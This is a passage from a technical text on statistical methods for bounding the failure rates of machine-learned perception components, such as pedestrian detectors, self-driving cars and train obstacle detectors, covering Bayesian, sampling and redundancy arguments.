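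The same arithmetic became widely known through self-driving cars. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from the 2013 death rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive that far without a death to support, at 95% confidence, the claim that its death rate is no higher. To show a 20% improvement on human drivers, with some deaths occurring during the test, they calculated that the fleet would have to drive nearly five billion miles. When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, Waymo, one of the main developers of self-driving cars, had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. A large enough fleet can reach 275 million miles, but the calculation assumes that the cars and their surroundings stay the same throughout, and a single death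 raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The bounds so far use only the test results. Engineers usually know more, such as how similar systems have performed or what they have verified about a backup. Bayesian methods combine this knowledge with the test results, but they normally require a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates. Few engineers could justify a complete prior. If they choose a convenient curve instead, it will contain assumptions they didn't intend, and the result will depend heavily on those assumptions when the test has few or no failures.

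Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the beliefs that the evidence supports. A typical one is "I am 80% confident that the failure probability is no more than 5 × 10⁻⁵". Many priors are consistent with such a statement. The method finds the one that, combined with the operating data, gives the least confidence in the claim, and reports that confidence.

Suppose the yard's assessor holds this belief, and suppose for now that the 10,000 encounters had produced no misses. The claim is that the rate is at most 3 × 10⁻⁴. The least favourable prior puts the whole 80% at exactly 5 × 10⁻⁵, because among the rates that meet the goal this one makes a clean test least likely. It puts the remaining 20% just above 3 × 10⁻⁴, where the claim is false but a clean test is as likely as it can be. The chance of a clean test is 61% at the lower rate and 5% at the higher one, so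 the assessor's confidence in the claim is

(0.8 × 0.61) / (0.8 × 0.61 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 98%

If the assessor had started with only 20% confidence in the goal, the same clean test would give 75%.

In general, let g be the goal, θ the prior confidence that the component meets it, and b the limit in the claim. After n failure-free demands, the guaranteed confidence is

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

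The yard actually had three misses, and when the data include failures, the assessor must also state the lowest miss rate the component could have. Suppose that rate is 10⁻⁵, and the claim is that the true rate is no higher than the bound of 7.75 × 10⁻⁴. The least favourable prior now puts the 80% at 10⁻⁵, where the chance of exactly three misses is about 0.015%, and the other 20% just above 7.75 × 10⁻⁴, where the chance is about 3.3%. The guaranteed confidence therefore drops below 2%.

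The prior belief causes this result, which seems absurd for a claim that the classical method supports at 95%. A detector that met the goal would average at most half a miss in the test, so three misses are strong evidence that this one doesn't meet it. The assessor stated no belief about rates between the goal and the claimed limit, so the method could assign those rates zero probability. An assessor who can justify some belief about that middle range should add it, which will raise the confidence.

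Zhao and colleagues extended the method to data with failures and applied it to the RAND problem, assuming a goal 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor with 90% prior confidence that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. With 10% prior confidence, the assessor needs 476 million miles, well above RAND's 275 million. They also tried less demanding figures for vehicles in restricted areas, such as farms and industrial sites. Fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough to support a limit of 10⁻³ per mile with a goal of 10⁻⁴ and 90% prior confidence, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three.

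The saving disappears quickly when failures occur. A uniform prior treats all rates as equally plausible and almost exactly reproduces the classical bound. If the limit is 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile and one death occurs during the test, this prior requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. The conservative method also cannot support any limit stricter than the goal, no matter how many miles the cars drive, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

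Zhao and colleagues warn against reusing a worst-case prior for another purpose, because the prior that gives the least confidence in a limit is generally not the one that gives the highest expected failure rate. An assessor who wants a cautious estimate of the yard's yearly misses has to find the prior that maximizes the expected number of misses, or the estimate may be too low.

### When the failure records lack detail

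A conservative method protects against the choice of prior, but not against missing data. Salako and Muhammad show this with records that count failures without giving their type. Their illustrative log of 50,000 decisions by a safety monitor contains two wrongly allowed movements and two false positives. The exact method gives an upper bound of 1.26 × 10⁻⁴ per decision for the wrongly allowed movements. In this simple case, if the log recorded only "four failures", the assessor would have to allow for all four being dangerous and use a more cautious bound of 1.83 × 10⁻⁴.

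In conservative Bayesian inference, recording the type of a failure can prevent an assessor from regaining confidence in a bound. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that works without failure until the assessor is 95% confident in an upper bound on its total failure probability, and then fails once. They calculate how many further correct decisions would restore that confidence. A finite number is always enough if the record doesn't give the type of failure, but no number is enough if it does and the assessor's only belief about the best achievable performance concerns the total failure probability.

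The reason is that the detailed record introduces a pessimistic possibility. Suppose the failure was a false alarm. The assessor's beliefs allow that a good monitor would sometimes miss a real problem but never raise a false alarm. If so, the false alarm must have come from a bad monitor, and no later run of successes can change that. If the record shows only "one failure", the assessor can't draw this conclusion, because a good monitor could also have failed by missing a real problem.

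That infinite requirement follows from an extreme belief that few assessors would hold. Salako and Muhammad therefore also consider an assessor who can rule out a zero probability for each type of failure and sets a minimum of 10⁻¹⁵ for both. Confidence can then recover, but if the failure comes after about 9 × 10¹¹ successes, recovery takes about 10¹³ more, roughly a thousand times the number calculated from the coarse record. These figures are illustrative and far beyond any real test. In the yard too, an assessor who has only a total can't assume that a worst-case calculation based on it is safe.

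For existing records that don't give the type of each failure, they also suggest repeating the calculation for every possible combination and reporting the lowest confidence. With two failures, the combinations are two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each. If there were no failures, the missing detail makes no difference. The yard can easily record what went wrong at the time of each failure, but it may be impossible to reconstruct a year later.

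### When the tests are correlated

Every bound above assumes independent tests. Suppose the yard's testers had staged 1,000 different scenes, replayed each one ten times with identical images, and found no misses. They would have 10,000 results but only 1,000 independent tests, and the bound would be 3 × 10⁻³ instead of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The testers could correct for this known repetition, but they may overlook subtler links between scenes, such as shared lighting.

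*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* builds this doubt into conservative Bayesian inference. Its model has two unknowns, the overall probability of failure and the probability that a test fails if the previous one did. The tests are independent if these are equal and positively correlated if the second is higher, in which case failures tend to cluster, and so do successes. The assessor states how confident they are that the tests are positively correlated.

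A small doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly raise the bound. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the 99% bound is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent. If the assessor instead gives positive correlation a probability of 0.35%, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,100 times as high. In the worst case that this doubt allows, every test in a run gives the same result, so a system that fails 10% of the time has a 90% chance of passing them all, however many there are.

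For the same reason, continued success can eventually reduce confidence. Even a very good system with independent failures will eventually fail, so an extremely long run without failures is improbable. Such a run remains probable if the tests are perfectly correlated or the test procedure overlooks failures. A few failures can help, because a run that includes both failures and successes rules out perfect correlation. Confidence also does not fall if the assessor has good reason to think the software might contain no faults. That belief is sometimes reasonable for a simple reactor protection system, but not for a learned detector.

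The bound of 0.1 is a worst case, not an estimate. It comes from arranging a 0.35% doubt in the least favorable way, in a model that allows perfect correlation. Showing that the 10,000 encounters involved different people, days and parts of the yard would provide evidence against that arrangement, but repeating the same scenes more times would not. No bound addresses whether those encounters occur as often in the test as in real operation.

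### Does the prior belief do most of the work?

An obvious objection to Zhao and colleagues' figure of 69 million miles is that it assumes most of the required confidence before any driving. The prior confidence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and the required 95% is 19 to 1, so the driving only has to improve the odds by a factor of about two. Starting from 10% confidence, it would have to improve them by a factor of 171.

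The objection is correct about the arithmetic. The usual reply is that every Bayesian method needs a prior, and that this one keeps the assumption small and visible. Critics can dispute "90% confident that the goal is met", but a complete prior curve may contain an equally strong assumption that nobody notices. Salako and Muhammad add that assessors can use established procedures for turning expert judgement into probabilities, as assessors did in a major American study of nuclear reactor risk. If experts could reasonably defend several values, the assessor should repeat the calculation with each and show how much the answer changes.

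This reply justifies the method, but not any particular claim of 90% prior confidence. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are as improbable as regulators require often turn out to be wrong. This is a reason to doubt high prior confidence even when it comes from careful people. Zhao and colleagues' example of what could support 90% is a vehicle in which simple, conventionally verified safety equipment backs up the learned parts. The figure would apply to the whole vehicle, so a developer couldn't use it for the network alone.

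The yard's detector has no such backup and no record from similar detectors, and its three misses are already evidence against an ambitious goal. The operator therefore has little basis for a strong prior, and the classical bound of 7.75 × 10⁻⁴, or 310 misses a year, is the better planning figure.

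## Checking that the test data represent real operation

The upper bound of 7.75 × 10⁻⁴ allows for chance, but not for a test run under the wrong conditions. If the yard's testers had worked only on dry summer days, another million encounters on such days would bring the bound closer to the dry-weather miss rate but give no information about the miss rate in rain. Ordinary accuracy testing has the same weakness. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) points out that such testing assumes the test set matches the operational profile. It adds that developers normally balance training data across categories so that the model does well on all of them. Such data don't show how common each category is in real use.

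### Reweighting by the operational profile

Suppose that 8,000 of the yard's test encounters took place by day, with 1 miss, and 2,000 at night, with 2 misses. Suppose also that half of the real encounters happen at night. The testers can then calculate a miss rate for each group and weight it by that group's share of real use:

p = Σ (share of real encounters) · (miss rate in the group)

| | Test encounters | Misses | Miss rate | Share of real encounters | Contribution to p |
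|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 8,000 | 1 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Night | 2,000 | 2 | 10 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Total | 10,000 | 3 | | 1 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

The estimate rises from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to about 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, or from 120 misses a fleet-year to 225.

Nearly all of the new figure comes from two misses at night. One more miss at night would have added 100 misses to the yearly estimate, while one more by day would have added 25. A cautious upper bound for the whole yard is about 860 misses a year. It is calculated by weighting the 97.5% upper bounds for day and night in the same way; 97.5% is used so that both bounds hold in at least 95% of repeated tests. The 860 figure is probably too high, because the two rates are unlikely to be at their bounds together, but it shows how little the testers learned about the night. If they had split the 10,000 encounters evenly between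 day and night, the standard deviation of the yearly estimate would have been about 95 misses instead of 144.

The shares also need evidence. The estimate is 190 misses a year if 40% of real encounters are at night, and 260 if 60% are. A traffic count can provide that evidence with fairly little effort, because no one has to check whether the detector was right.

Weighting corrects only for the differences that the groups capture. If all 2,000 night encounters took place under the lamps at the main gate, the night rate applies to lit places, and no weight can turn it into a rate for dark ones. A kind of encounter that never appeared in the test has no miss rate to weight. Finer groups capture more differences but soon leave too little data in each group. Two levels of light, three kinds of weather and five postures make 30 groups, and three misses can fall in at most three of them.

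The day–night split adds another assumption to the example, so the later sections keep the unweighted 3 × 10⁻⁴ as their baseline.

### Dividing the input space into cells

Dong and colleagues apply the same weighted sum to a much finer division of the possible inputs, with cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same right answer. For each cell, they estimate how often real inputs fall in it and how often the model misclassifies them. The sum is their estimate of the probability that the model misclassifies the next input.

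Dong and colleagues choose the cell size from the data. In the image datasets that earlier researchers examined, images with different correct labels always lay some minimum distance apart, so a cell smaller than that distance should contain only one kind of object. They estimate the frequencies with kernel density estimation, which spreads each recorded input into a small smooth hump and adds up the humps. To estimate the failure probability, they generate random inputs inside the cell and count the model's wrong answers. They compare the answers with the true label, rather than checking only that the answers are stable, because a classifier that labels everything "dog" is perfectly stable but useless.

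The paper's simplest demonstration is a problem posed by Siemens Mobility, in which a model classifies points on a square. The square is divided into 62,500 cells, and the plain average of their error rates is 0.30%. Weighting each cell by how often points fall in it raises the estimate to 0.49%, because the errors lie near the middle of the square, where the points are densest. The paper gives an upper bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate, but its formula produces that figure only if the number printed as the variance, 0.000004, is really a standard deviation. If the number is a variance, the bound is about 0.88%.

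The method's results can be far from the ordinary test error, in either direction:

| Model | Test error | Estimated misclassification probability |
|---|---|---|
| Points on a square | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Small photographs, normal training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Small photographs, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

Adversarial training, which uses images that an algorithm has altered to cause mistakes, nearly doubles the test error on photographs but cuts the estimated misclassification probability by more than two thirds. The estimation method also tests noisy versions of each photograph, and the normally trained model performs poorly on these. Its estimate of 31.5% therefore predicts real failures only if real cameras produce such noise as often as the method assumes. Dong and colleagues treat every input in a cell as equally likely, but acknowledge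 that natural variation, such as changes in lighting, may follow a different pattern.

The result for the digits needs more caution because the method gives a rate 50 times lower than the test error. If the test set represents real use, its error rate estimates the same quantity directly. An assessor should therefore find out why the two rates disagree before relying on the lower one.

In the main case study, a simulated underwater vehicle inspects equipment in a tank and has to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. Each camera image has 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 numbers. Even splitting each number's range in half would produce 2^196,608 cells, too many to examine. Dong and colleagues trained a second network to compress each image to eight numbers and estimated the frequencies in that smaller space. They then tested a random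 sample of cells, each with a radius of 0.06, around images rebuilt from the compressed ones.

On test images, the normally trained detector had a mean average precision of 0.917, where 1 is perfect, and the adversarially trained one had 0.854. However, the adversarially trained detector again had the lower estimated misclassification probability. Dong and colleagues plot this probability against the number of cells sampled but do not state a value in the text, so the case study is more useful for comparing the two detectors than for forecasting failures. They also tested a real wheeled robot that reads traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered its precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and they warn that such a large loss can make a robot less reliable overall.

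Compression makes the calculation possible but introduces errors. The rebuilt images keep the main features but blur the background, which may remove the details that confuse a detector. The final variance includes only the uncertainty from sampling some of the cells, not the uncertainty in each cell's frequency and failure probability. In the full version of the method, a cell without labelled data takes its "right" answer from a majority vote of the model's own outputs, so a region where the model is always wrong counts as error-free. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

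The method seems most reliable when there are few inputs. For a medical model with 11 inputs, which predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients, it agreed with an estimate from 100,000 plain random samples. It would be less conclusive for the yard because it covers only classification, while a miss there also depends on whether the detector reports the person in time. It also learns its frequencies from the recorded data, so if 20% of the recordings come from the night, night encounters will have a 20% weight in the result, even if their real share is different.

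### Whether a representative test set is possible

In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos argue that building a representative image set is infeasible in most domains. Dataset builders usually choose some categories, decide how many images each should have, and collect the images from search engines or with their own cameras. Survey statisticians call this quota sampling, and it lacks the guarantees of random sampling. For example, a set collected from the internet cannot include images that were never posted there.

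The core of the argument is a formula for how far measured accuracy is likely to be from true accuracy:

mean squared error = ρ² · (N − 1)/n · (1 − n/N) · σ²

Here N is the number of images the model could meet, n is the number tested, and σ² is the variance of the model's score across images. The important term is ρ, the correlation between an image being in the test and the model getting it right. Random selection keeps ρ close to zero, but other ways of collecting images may not, and nobody can estimate ρ from the test set alone. In the paper's example, testers examine half of all possible images and ρ is 0.1, which social scientists would call small. The typical error is then up to 5 percentage points, no better than that of a random sample of 100 images.

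That illustration doesn't apply to rare failures. It sets σ² to its largest value, 1/4, which is the variance for a model that is right half the time. Suppose testers examined half of all encounters in a yard where the detector misses 0.03%. In the worst case, every miss would fall in the examined half or every miss would fall in the unexamined half. The measured rate would then be 0.06% or zero, so it could never be off by 5 percentage points.

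However, rare failures make the problem worse relative to the rate itself. If the yard's true miss rate is the reweighted 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ and the population is the year's 400,000 encounters, then by the same formula a correlation of less than 0.002 is enough for 10,000 test encounters to show 3 × 10⁻⁴. This means that encounters ending in a miss had about half the usual chance of entering the test. Ten times as many encounters, collected in the same way, would still show about half the true rate.

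Goldman and Tsotsos are therefore right that a larger test set cannot cure biased selection. They also conclude that measured performance is probably far from true performance. Much of their evidence concerns general image collections. Classifiers trained on two of these, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, did much worse on new test sets that researchers had assembled by the same process. Those collections do not represent any particular site, whereas a component that works at one site has a much narrower population of inputs.

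They allow an exception for such cases. A tester could collect every X-ray taken at one hospital over a year and treat them as a random sample of that hospital's X-rays, provided the images change little from year to year. Extending the result to nearby hospitals also requires assuming that their X-rays follow the same distribution.

The yard resembles the hospital more than the internet because its operator controls every camera. At 0.5 encounters an hour, 10,000 encounters take about 20,000 vehicle-hours of recordings, which the fleet produces in nine days. Nine consecutive days would cover only one season, so the operator should pick hours at random from the whole year. The vehicles must save all the video from those hours, because video saved only when the detector reports a person would leave out the people it missed completely. Staged encounters avoid that problem, but people who know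 they are in a test may move differently from people at work.

### Wrong labels

Even a random sample gives the wrong rate if the labels are wrong. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel four widely used image datasets, with at least 11 people judging each object. Experts then searched samples of the images for anything still unlabelled. The original labels missed 11.1% of the visible objects in Cityscapes and 41.5% in KITTI, both driving datasets, though the KITTI figure includes regions that its makers had deliberately marked to be ignored. When only objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators identified with high agreement were counted, the missing labels came to 3.6% of the original number in Cityscapes and 2.4% in KITTI. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) also found errors in KITTI's pedestrian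 labels, even when it counted only evident ones.

Wrong labels can raise or lower the measured miss rate. If a label records a person where there is only a coat on a hook, a detector that correctly reports nobody is scored as having missed someone. Suppose this happens in one encounter in 1,000. A perfect detector would then appear to miss 10 people in 10,000 encounters, more than three times the yard's actual count. No measured miss rate can be expected to fall below the rate of such labels. The test data could support a limit of ten misses a year only if such labels were rarer than one in 40,000 encounters.

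Testers can remove this floor by checking every apparent miss by hand, which is little work when there are only three. People whom the labellers overlooked are harder to find, because if the detector also missed them, the label and the output agree and nobody checks again. Penquitt and colleagues found that unlabelled objects were mostly small, partly hidden or crowded together, and a detector is also likely to have difficulty detecting these. If labellers had overlooked ten people in the yard's recordings and the detector had missed three of those, the true count would be six misses instead of the reported three.

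Software for finding label errors is little help so far. Penquitt and colleagues report that current methods work well on artificial errors but poorly on real ones. They also found that on some datasets annotators tend to confirm whatever label they are shown, which is a good reason not to show labellers the detector's output. In a staged encounter, the tester knows a person is there, so the yard could use staged encounters to check the labellers and random recordings to estimate the rate.

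In the same study, the new labels changed the models' performance scores but left their ranking largely the same. Better labels therefore matter less for choosing between detectors than for a safety calculation, which uses the error rate itself.

### Oversampling rare cases in simulation

Some dangerous situations are too rare for a random sample to contain. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the chance of a crash in any one time step of driving between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, so even very large datasets give noisy estimates. Testers therefore create the rare situations in a simulator far more often than they really occur, and correct for this with importance sampling. They weight each simulated case by its real probability divided by its probability in the test, then estimate the failure probability as the sum of the weights of the failures divided by the total number of cases.

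The day and night calculation was an example of this weighting. Night made up 50% of real encounters but 20% of test encounters, so each night miss has a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and each day miss has a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The weighted misses total 5.625 over 10,000 encounters, which gives the same miss rate as before, 5.6 × 10⁻⁴.

Importance sampling helps most with rare situations. Suppose that in 0.1% of real encounters a person steps out from between two parked trailers, and that the detector misses 2% of these people. A simulation of 10,000 ordinary encounters would include about ten such people and would probably show no misses among them. If the testers make half of the 10,000 encounters this kind, they can expect 100 misses, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated contribution to the miss rate is then 2 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, or 8 misses a fleet-year, with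 a standard deviation of about 10% of the estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) reports a larger advantage for its version of the technique. To cut the error to a tenth, plain sampling needed roughly 100 times as many runs, and importance sampling needed roughly ten times as many.

Badly chosen cases can make the estimate worse than one from plain sampling. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that some weights can become very large and that the search may overlook whole kinds of failure. Suppose people walking normally make up 70% of real encounters, but the testers, trying to find failures, give them only 1% of the simulated ones. Each miss of such a person has a weight of 70, so a single miss would add 2,800 misses to the yearly estimate. If the simulation produces no such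 misses, the estimate could be far too low, and the results would not show it.

A study can also search for failures without applying the weighting. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) simulated a vehicle cutting in front of a commercial self-driving truck and added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position to test its planning software. With errors drawn at random, 2,000 runs produced no collision. They then trained a reinforcement-learning program to choose errors that cause collisions, and 94.6% of its 300 runs ended in a collision. A second program, which learned to generate a variety of dangerous errors, caused collisions in nine of 300 runs (3%). Four of the nine were physically unavoidable by the time the truck could have braked, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five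 to the planner.

Neither 94.6% nor 3% is a collision rate for the truck, because both programs searched for dangerous cases and the study does not reweight their results to match how often those cases occur in real driving. The 2,000 random runs had no collisions, so by the rule of three, the collision probability per cut-in is below 0.15% at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to position errors of the kind the simulation used.

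Warner and colleagues modelled those errors with a bell-shaped distribution that widens with distance, rather than measuring them on a real truck. They treat the distribution as an upper limit on the sensors' errors and argue that a sensor within the limit should be at least as safe. This is reasonable for small errors in position, but it does not cover a detector that completely loses the other vehicle for a second, which is the kind of failure that matters most in the yard.

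Importance weights correct for the testers' choice of cases, but they can't correct for a simulator whose images are easier or harder than real ones. Dong and colleagues accept simulation as evidence if its realism is justified, its scenarios cover enough of real use, and some real tests confirm it. The yard could stage 200 real encounters in which someone steps out from between trailers. At the simulated miss rate of 2%, the testers should expect four misses. Twelve would be strong evidence against the simulator, but anything from one to eight could easily occur by chance. Even if the real miss rate were 4%, the testers would see eight or fewer misses more than half the time.

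## Carrying model errors through to system failures

The yard's testers counted whole encounters, so each miss they recorded was already a failure of the detector. Many published tests count single images instead, and an engineer with only those results must work out how image errors combine into a failure of the detector. The engineer must then account for anything that might still prevent harm, such as a second sensor. Both steps involve multiplying probabilities, and the answer can be wrong by a factor of hundreds if the engineer treats errors that tend to occur together as independent.

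### Combining images into a missed sign

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through the first step for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi toward a "No Entry" sign. Pai adapted the system from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). A neural network checks each image from a forward-facing camera for the sign. A simple rule then confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of 12 images. If the rule fails to confirm a real sign, the pilots get no warning.

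The system has about 1.2 seconds to collect those images. It has to detect signs from 85 metres away. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 metres while braking, which leaves about 19 metres to find the sign.

The budget is 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per taxi operation. The earlier analysis allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs and halved it because an aircraft encounters two signs per flight on average. The budget is therefore, in effect, a limit for each sign.

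Let q be the chance that the network misses the sign in one image. The rule fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more of the 12 images. If the misses are independent, the chance of this is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

The failure probability equals the budget when q is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, or one missed image in ten, to leave a margin. The calculated failure probability is then 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one missed sign in 20,000, which is a quarter of the budget.

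Dmitriev and colleagues had allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image. According to Pai, they used the Poisson distribution with little justification, although they acknowledged that the binomial formula is more precise. They also required only five detections to confirm a sign. The binomial formula shows how much that threshold matters:

| Detections needed to confirm | Misses that cause a failure | Miss rate per image that uses the whole budget |
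|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 or more | 0.083 |
| 6 | 7 or more | 0.124 |
| 5 | 8 or more | 0.172 |

Most of the difference between 0.19 and 0.124 comes from the threshold, not the choice of distribution. With a threshold of five, a miss rate of 0.19 would give 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per sign, twice the budget.

A lower threshold makes false warnings more likely. If the network reported a sign that wasn't there in 5% of images, independently each time, lowering the threshold from six to five would make a false confirmation about 17 times as likely. Pai leaves false detections out of the analysis and acknowledges that its requirements are too optimistic as a result.

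### Images that fail together

The 12 images show nearly the same scene, so if the sign is faded or the sun is directly behind it, the network may well miss it in all of them. In the extreme case, the network either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. A miss rate of 0.1 per image then gives 0.1 failures per sign, 500 times the budget. Requiring 6 detections in 12 would not reduce this rate, and the network would need a miss rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per image to meet the budget.

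Milder dependence can also exceed the budget. Suppose one sign in 100 is hard to see and the network misses it in 90% of images, while it misses the other signs in about 9.2% of images. The average miss rate is still 0.1, but the system fails on nearly every hard sign and therefore on about 1% of all signs, which is 50 times the budget. If the network never recognises one sign in 5,000, those failures alone equal the budget, although they add only 0.0002 to the miss rate per image, too small a change for any practical test of single images to detect.

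Testers can look for this problem by keeping the images in their original sequences. If misses were independent at a rate of 0.1, the network would miss a sign in all 12 images about once in 10¹² approaches. Finding even one sequence in which it missed all 12 is therefore enough to reject independence.

### Setting a requirement and verifying it

Pai concedes that the images in a sequence are not independent, but replies that the binomial formula only sets requirements and cannot be used to verify them. Developers must test the finished component on real, correlated sequences, and the budget itself is one of the requirements they must meet. Pai also argues that the requirements satisfy the budget "by construction".

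The point about verification is right. A test of the whole component on real sequences counts missed signs directly, whatever caused them. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the component meets the budget takes 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. But the claim about construction holds only if misses are independent, and Pai has conceded that they are not. A supplier given only the limit of 0.1 per image could meet it and still deliver a component with a failure rate 500 times the budget.

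The limit per image is still useful for rejecting networks. Suppose that some signs are harder to see than others, but that the misses for any one sign are independent. Doubling the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.2 makes a failure 78 times as likely, so hard signs add far more failures than easy signs prevent. At these rates, differences between signs can only make the system fail more often than the formula predicts. A network that misses more than 12.4% of images is therefore over budget, but one that misses fewer may be too.

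Dependence also affects how much test data the developers need. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent samples are enough for the measured error rate to be within 0.012 of the true one, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger gap. At 12 images per approach, about 2,200 approaches would supply that many images. But if the images in each approach succeed or fail together, the developers have only about 2,200 independent samples.

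### From a dangerous situation to a crash

Pai's calculation stops at the missed warning. The safety-case template by Salay and colleagues continues to the crash. For each dangerous situation that a hazard analysis has identified, it multiplies three probabilities:

P(crash) = P(situation) · P(error pattern, given the situation) · P(crash, given both)

These probabilities can be multiplied without assuming independence, because each is conditional on the earlier ones. The total risk is the sum over all the situations, plus an allowance for any that the analysis missed. Salay and colleagues mention that this allowance could be based on an American list of pre-crash situations, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes and leaves out 0.6%.

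The template can also divide each situation by viewing conditions, such as rain or crowding, that make errors more likely without changing how the car should drive. When developers retrain the detector, they only need to remeasure its error rates. The structure of the argument and the figures for how often each situation occurs stay the same.

Their case study covers the stopped car described earlier, where a crash takes at least 14 missed frames. The approaching car travels at up to 40 km/h and uses a detector that works from laser distance measurements, ten times a second. The longest approach lasts 55 frames. Salay and colleagues estimated the miss rate from a public driving dataset, treating scenes with more than ten objects within 40 metres as crowded:

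| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames, at that bound | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two chances by the shares of scenes gives about 10⁻⁴ per approach. Salay and colleagues assume that the car meets a stopped vehicle at every junction and that junctions are 500 metres apart. At top speed the car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so 0.22% of frames mark the end of such an approach. They also assume that 14 misses always lead to a crash, so the third probability is 1. The product of the three probabilities is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

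This figure is a probability per frame, or per tenth of a second. An hour has 36,000 frames, so the result is about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one every 126 hours. Reading the figure as an hourly rate would underestimate the risk by a factor of 36,000. The true rate could be much lower, because several assumptions are deliberately pessimistic.

Crowded scenes account for 89% of the total, even though the detector missed slightly fewer frames in them. This is because the test had only 67 crowded frames, with three misses, so the upper bound on the miss rate is 11%, far above the measured 4.5%. Using the upper bound makes 14 misses in 55 frames about 20,000 times as likely. Even 11% is too low, because Salay and colleagues used a normal approximation, which is unreliable with three misses. The exact binomial method gives 15.4% at the same confidence level, which would make the final result about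 16 times as high. Testing more crowded scenes would improve this estimate more than any refinement of the template.

The calculation also treats missed frames as independent. Salay and colleagues accept this for typical cars but concede that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 1,000 went undetected in every frame, the chance of a hazardous error pattern would be at least 10⁻³ per approach, ten times the calculated figure.

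### Redundant channels on a freight train

Designers often add a second channel, a separate path from sensor to decision, to catch what the first misses. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) apply this idea to driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. They claim that cameras alone can keep the rate of undetected obstacles below 10⁻⁷ an hour, the limit they adopt for such trains.

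The train's obstacle detector has three modules, each with two channels. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. The train therefore continues toward an obstacle only if all six channels miss it. The drawback is that a false alarm from any channel can stop the train.

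Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice a day. If all the misses are independent, the calculation is:

- Both channels in a module miss the obstacle: 0.04² = 0.0016
- All three modules miss it: 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹
- Undetected obstacles per hour: (2/24) · 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰

The result is nearly 300 times below the limit. (The paper gives the rate for a single module as 6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, but its own inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. This doesn't affect the final figure.)

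The 4% figure is assumed, not measured on this system. Gleirscher and colleagues cite published reports suggesting that neither type of channel could yet achieve a miss rate below 2%. They also propose statistical tests to support the rest of the argument.

One test checks for kinds of obstacle that the network has not learned to recognise. Testers use a mathematical method to divide the images that the network classifies as obstacles into connected groups. They then draw random obstacle images from a large database until every group has appeared. Next, they assume that the network misses one more kind of obstacle and calculate how many images they would need to draw to be almost certain of finding it. If they draw that many without finding it, they conclude that the original groups were complete.

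Gleirscher and colleagues propose this test because counting errors takes too many images when errors are rare, but the test has the same problem. By the rule of three, ruling out a kind of obstacle that makes up one in a million obstacles takes about three million images at 95% confidence. The database must also resemble what trains encounter on real tracks.

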